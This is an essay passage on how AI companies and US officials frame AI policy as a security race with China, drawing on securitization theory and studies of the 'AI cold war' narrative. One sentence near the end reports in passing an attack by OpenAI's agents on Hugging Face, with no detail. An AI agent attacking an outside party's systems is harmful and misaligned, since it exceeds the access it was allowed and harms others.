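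The charge is weaker for safety rules. Amodei replied in a footnote to his January essay that SB 53 and the RAISE Act "do not apply at all" to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. This overstates the exemption, because some of SB 53's lighter duties also cover smaller developers of frontier models. But the heaviest duties do apply to companies like his own, so these laws are a poor way to keep out startups. Supporting them is not much of a sacrifice for Anthropic either, because complying costs it less than 0.1% of its revenue, even on a high estimate.

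Amodei's November proposals would burden Anthropic more. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay its own research, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, although a single national rule would be cheaper for Anthropic to follow. A company trying only to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for these measures. But the wait would slow Anthropic's American competitors equally, so Anthropic would probably keep its place among them. Chinese companies would not have to wait, which gives Anthropic both a commercial and a safety reason to want export controls on them.

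Anthropic's relations with the government are less useful as evidence. Amodei wrote that people had warned him to stop criticizing official policy, but that Anthropic's valuation had grown more than sixfold in the year the company had been speaking out. This growth counters the claim that speaking out is bad for business, but it also means that doing so had not yet hurt the company much.

On June 12, 2026, the administration used export controls against Anthropic itself, though not clearly because of the company's views on China. It barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, so it shut off both models for every customer until the government lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). An official blamed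 the company's "recklessness" in handling concerns about Fable 5, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, ruled out the return of Anthropic, which had held a $200 million Pentagon contract, as a supplier. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) also reported that he saw export controls as a way to discipline American developers. Anthropic had asked for export controls, including limits on some model weights, to hold back China.

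Nvidia's arguments deserve the same scrutiny, since its policy on China also matched its commercial interests. Neither company's interests show that its argument is wrong, but Anthropic's support for chip controls is weak evidence that they work, and Nvidia's opposition was weak evidence that they fail.

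## How company interests reinforce the security frame

Nvidia and Anthropic wanted opposite rules on chip sales to China, but each defended its preference as the way for America to win. Both assumed that AI policy is about winning. This is the security frame, in which people treat AI policy as a matter of national survival or defense, making it easier to set ordinary rules aside. Companies helped build the frame, and many of them gain from it.

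### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described this process in a 1998 book and called it securitization. A speaker presents an issue as an existential threat to something an audience values, such as the nation. If the audience accepts the claim, it tolerates measures that break the normal rules. If the audience rejects it, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move", as E-International Relations explains. Scholars call this approach the Copenhagen School because Buzan and Wæver were leading members of the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025).

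*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that securitizing an issue means only portraying it persuasively as a threat, whether or not the threat is real. A critic who says that Washington has securitized AI has therefore not shown that the fear of China is mistaken. The Copenhagen scholars were still wary of securitization because emergency measures escape the bargaining and oversight of normal politics.

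Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also distinguish threats from risks. A threat comes from an enemy and seems to call for defense, even by secret or exceptional means. Officials manage a risk with precautions such as safety margins. State safety bills mostly treat AI as a risk, while in the competition argument a Chinese lead counts as a threat.

The theory fits several episodes in American AI policy, though the speakers did not always succeed:

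| Speaker and claim | Audience | Exceptional measure | Did the audience accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The national security commission, 2021: America was likely to lose its AI leadership to China | The Biden administration | Broad export controls on chips | Yes, in October 2022 |
| OpenAI, 2025: without fair use for AI training, the race is over | The White House | Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Partly; Trump agreed in a speech, but his plan left it out |
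| Advertisers and lobbyists, 2025: state laws would help China | The Senate | A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | No, by 99 votes to 1 |
| David Sacks, May 2026, as *Politico* reported: federal testing would slow releases | President Trump | Calling off a planned order | Yes, though Trump signed a weaker one in June |

Chip controls are the clearest example of an emergency measure, because the government restricted a large, legal trade on security grounds. In the other three cases, the speakers wanted the government to hold back or to exempt AI companies from rules. That is a less obvious emergency measure, but it still gives one industry special treatment in the name of national survival.

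An audience can also accept the claimed threat from China but reject the measure proposed to counter it. Abiri notes that at the May 2025 hearing with Sam Altman, Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Cruz later led the Senate effort for the moratorium, while Cantwell has opposed overriding state laws. President Biden said in his January 2025 farewell address that America must lead the world in AI and that AI could create new threats without safeguards.

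Personal experience may explain some of these refusals. According to *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), securitization is less likely to succeed where abstract talk of danger conflicts with what people know from their own work. Its example is European companies, whose good experiences in Chinese markets compete with American warnings. Something similar may have happened in the Senate, where the abstract danger of China competed with complaints from musicians and parents about cloned voices and chatbots.

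### How interest keeps the frame in place

Officials often cannot judge what a frontier model can do, so they rely on the people who build it. Altman was probably right when he told senators that the American lead was not large, but his company was also seeking relief from state laws, and a small lead made that request sound more urgent. Wu (2025) argues in the *Harvard National Security Journal* that technology companies in both the United States and China increasingly act as co-regulators.

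This dependence has eased a little since CAISI, the government's testing center, began its own measurements of the gap. But American developers still decide whether to give its staff access to a model before release.

People also move between companies, investors and government. Jacob Helberg, who advised the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, cofounded the Hill & Valley Forum. Technology executives and lawmakers first met there in March 2023 to counter Chinese influence on the American technology industry, according to the AI Now Institute. Helberg is now the under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment.

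Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, according to Transformer. Appointments like his put people in office who already believe in the race with China, but they do not show that former employers dictate policy. A president who wants to beat China will look for advisers who agree with him, and many such people work in the technology industry.

Donors who worry about AI safety have also strengthened the security frame. Open Philanthropy funded the think tank whose former staff helped prepare the 2022 chip controls. It also funded RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during the Biden presidency. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

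The foundation's stated concern was global catastrophe, not profit, and many of the people it supported wanted more regulation. They still helped persuade Washington that whoever reached AGI first might gain a decisive advantage, a belief that companies could later use to oppose safety rules. But funding does not determine what people conclude. For example, the foundation is also the main funder of Transformer, which published one of the sharpest criticisms of the race narrative.

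Government spending justified by rivalry with China gives more companies a reason to talk about that rivalry. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million defense contract in 2022, and in 2025 its chief executive paid for the newspaper advertisement about the "AI war".

Other companies moved in the same direction, possibly for the money. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses of its models in January 2024, Meta offered its Llama models for national security work that November, and Google changed its rules in February 2025 to allow weapons and surveillance. By then, OpenAI was making more of its policy arguments on security grounds, including its argument about copyright.

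Companies hurt by policies won in the name of rivalry with China rarely reject the rivalry itself. Chip controls angered Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle by closing off foreign markets. Nvidia responded by arguing that America wins when the world buys American chips. The dispute over whether to sell chips thus became a dispute over how to beat China, and Nvidia too adopted the security frame.

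Officials then repeat what companies tell them, sometimes without the caveats. Altman told a Senate subcommittee that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the subcommittee's next hearing, its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". This example is about AI's benefits rather than China, but the order of events is unusually clear.

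Once officials accept the security frame, people who question it can look disloyal. Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for more international cooperation on AI regulation. The head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project responded that Chinese propagandists wanted Americans to stop building data centers, and that lawmakers calling for more regulation were "walking right into it". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. By November he was leading talks with China on testing models, so officials can use the security frame and still negotiate.

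### What researchers have found

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He also argues that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

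He developed the argument with Liu, Snell and Hashim in *When the Chips are Down* (2026). The companion article for Transformer, written by one of the four, traces the narrative from 2017 onward through speeches, advertisements, lobbying documents, appointments and contracts, then compares it with Chinese policy. Companies and officials used the same narrative to justify chip controls under Biden and deregulation under Trump. OpenAI's submission for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal.

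According to the article, China's AI+ Initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a state project to build AGI through scale would need. This is good evidence that the Chinese government is not running such a project. It is weaker evidence about the Chinese companies that say they want AGI, though they have far less money than their American competitors.

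In *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks (2025) reviewed 62 publications selected from a search of two academic databases for the phrase "AI cold war", along with reports by government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks. They traced the phrase to an October 2018 article in *Wired*. They found that supporters of the narrative mostly argue that AI has both civilian and military uses and that China and Russia are investing in it to change the balance of power.

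Critics argue that the narrative of AI competition with China exaggerates China's abilities and serves technology companies and defense contractors. Some compare it to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials overestimated Soviet forces. Critics also blame the rhetoric for scaring off talent. The Justice Department's China Initiative, under which the FBI investigated scientists for ties to China, led some Chinese American researchers to consider leaving the country. If enough had left, the policy would have reduced the American lead it was meant to protect.

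Some of this criticism is out of date. Critics cited the number of notable models each country had produced, 61 in the United States and 15 in China, or the market value of each country's technology companies. The best Chinese models are now only four to eight months behind, which makes it harder to call China a distant competitor. He and Heeks found less disagreement about commercial motives, but several of the works they cite on that point rely on the AI Now Institute's 2023 timeline or on short remarks.

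In its 2025 chapter, the AI Now Institute argues that companies first used the arms-race narrative to resist privacy and antitrust laws, and that the government now also uses it to justify subsidies, direct investment and export controls. The institute calls this "AI arms race 2.0". It traces the shift to Biden officials such as Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and not only to Trump's industry appointees. The institute openly campaigns against concentrated corporate power. Its account of what companies and officials did is well documented with press reports and official documents, but it did not sample this evidence systematically.

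Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* analyzes all six "Oversight of AI" hearings held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses. Leach grouped passages by theme and noted the assumptions behind them. Industry witnesses and senators repeatedly expressed three ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. She calls the last of these AI nationalism.

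Her evidence that industry taught senators these ideas is mixed. She quotes Senator Chris Coons warning at the first hearing about Chinese AI spreading the Communist Party's values, and presents this as a senator taking up an industry theme. But the clearest industry statements about foreign competition that she quotes came later, from William Dally of Nvidia at the third hearing and Rijul Gupta at the fifth. Senator Cory Booker also said that the AI genie could not go back into the bottle, two hearings before Dally used the same image.

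Leach counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants, though elsewhere she gives a total of 21 witnesses. The ten appear to include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom she labels as both academics and industry figures. Bengio had signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, so he hardly represented the companies that wanted to go faster. Industry witnesses still made up a large share of the total, but they agreed with each other less than the count suggests.

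Two studies of official documents suggest that the security frame has not taken over American policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 texts by government bodies, technical experts and news outlets. In the table, the percentages are shares of all the codes they assigned to each document:

| Code | National security commission's report | Biden's 2023 executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
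| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference partly reflects each body's job, since a national security commission will look for threats to national security. They also consider whether the Trump and Biden administrations saw AI differently, but call the evidence inconclusive because an executive order Trump signed in 2020 was closer to the language of risk.

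*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which words appear near each other in official texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, "risk" had the most connections, and "safety" was most closely associated with "robustness" and "reliability". In the Chinese texts, the word for safety, which also means security, was closest to "stability". This suggests that American officials often wrote about AI as a technical problem to manage. However, the American document it names is Biden's order, which Trump revoked, so the result may apply more to the Biden years.

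None of this research can establish that company interests caused a policy. The researchers worked mainly from public texts, which record what people said but not what persuaded them. They also chose episodes in which the race narrative was prominent. To isolate the companies' influence, someone would have to compare similar decisions with and without lobbying about China, and include the many cases in which the lobbying failed. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells left companies out of their sample.

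The studies are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. He and Heeks cite the AI Now Institute, and later papers repeat Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion. A project described at a June 2026 conference (BISA, 2026) examines how the defense companies Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI describe AI threats to justify their own role. It would fill a gap in the research, though speeches and documents cannot establish what the companies privately believe.

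### Belief, interest and officials who held the view first

Officials had reasons to fear China before AI companies lobbied them about it. Washington began shifting its attention to Asia in 2011, and the first Trump administration's National Security Strategy named China a "strategic competitor" in 2017, a year before Mark Zuckerberg cited Chinese competition to the Senate. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how officials' concern shifted in 2021 and 2022 from the misuse of advanced AI in general to China specifically. Suspicion of China probably came first, and people from industry helped apply it to AI.

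*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) found that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, scholars and the public. Zeng attributes this partly to old anxieties about falling behind in technology and to the government's concern for its own survival. A government can therefore securitize AI without private companies taking the lead. American companies may have strengthened the security frame, or directed it against safety rules, without being necessary for it to exist.

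Sincere belief also explains much of the security frame. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation they had with senior Biden officials "came back to China", according to Transformer. This is some evidence of sincerity because officials can speak more freely on background than in a speech, though they still expect to see their views in print. A speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* said that people on both sides "absolutely see this as a race", but that Americans focus on it too much because it is a simple story about a complicated economy.

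Company interest is most useful for explaining when the argument about China appears and what people use it to ask for. Fear of China alone would not lead a lawmaker to protect Facebook from antitrust law, relax copyright and block state rules on chatbots, but Silicon Valley companies wanted all of these. The timing also fits, because OpenAI had already asked for most of what it requested in March 2025 before DeepSeek's R1 gave it a new reason to ask.

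These explanations can all be true at once, and company interests can shape the debate without anyone lying. If ten analysts sincerely disagree about how dangerous a Chinese lead would be, companies will tend to hire, fund and quote the ones whose views help them, and officials will hear those views more often.

### Testing whether companies mean it

Nobody can observe a company's sincerity directly, but some of its choices are more informative than others. Useful questions include:

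- Does the company keep making the argument when acting on it would cost money?
- Does it accept other policies that follow from the same beliefs about China?
- Does its position change when the evidence about China changes, or when its own interests do?

Advertising spending does not count as a cost here, because a company may expect to earn it back through lighter regulation. A company's results on these tests also do not determine whether its argument about China is sound.

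| Company | A choice that could have cost it something | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip controls closed a large market | Opposed them and argued that selling helps America win |
| Meta | Publishing its models also gives them to China | Kept defending open models |
| OpenAI | State rules still did not bind Chinese developers in practice | Moved from opposing state rules to supporting one |
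| Anthropic | The government used export controls against its own models | Asked for tighter chip controls five months later |

Nvidia is the clearest case. When the rivalry with China became a reason to restrict its sales, the company argued that the restrictions were a mistake. At the 2023 hearing, Dally asked senators to balance national security against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area", as if the lead were a separate goal. Phenomenal World (2025) describes an earlier consensus that put national security before selling key technology to rivals, and says it broke down partly because American technology companies sought profits abroad.

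Nvidia may sincerely believe that dependence on American chips weakens China. But it also promotes what it calls "sovereign AI", in which each country produces its own AI with its own infrastructure, data and workers. In Washington the company talks about spreading American technology, while abroad it offers governments more independence, and both messages help it sell more chips.

Meta changed its attitude to China when its circumstances changed. In 2016, Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square, which Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. Two years later, he warned the Senate about Chinese competitors. He may have learned something about China by then, but he also faced the threat of regulation at home.

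Meta's defense of open models is harder to judge, because the argument that the world should build on American models is coherent and also suits Meta's business. Meta's public record contains no clear example of the company supporting a measure against China that would have done its business much harm.

OpenAI's support for chip controls is weak evidence of its sincerity, because it buys advanced chips and does not sell them to China. Its stated beliefs would also lead it to support the controls, since Altman and Amodei have both said that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025). The institute also reports that OpenAI threatened to move its business elsewhere if the US government did not support it enough, which is hard to reconcile with its view that American leadership is vital to the free world.

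The change in OpenAI's position on state laws is more useful evidence. In March 2025 it objected that these laws did not bind Chinese developers, but in May 2026 it backed the Illinois bill. State laws still did not bind Chinese developers, and the gap with China had not clearly widened. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face cannot explain the change, because it happened two months later. OpenAI may have decided that the state laws were less burdensome than it had feared, which would be a sincere reason. In that case, the burden of the rules mattered more to its position than China did.

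Anthropic's support for chip controls in 2025 also cost it little, since Nvidia bore most of the expense. By November 2026 Amodei had seen officials use export controls against his own company's models, and he still asked for tighter ones on China. The waiting periods he proposed at the same time would slow Anthropic, so they are better evidence than his support for export controls that he means what he says about the danger.
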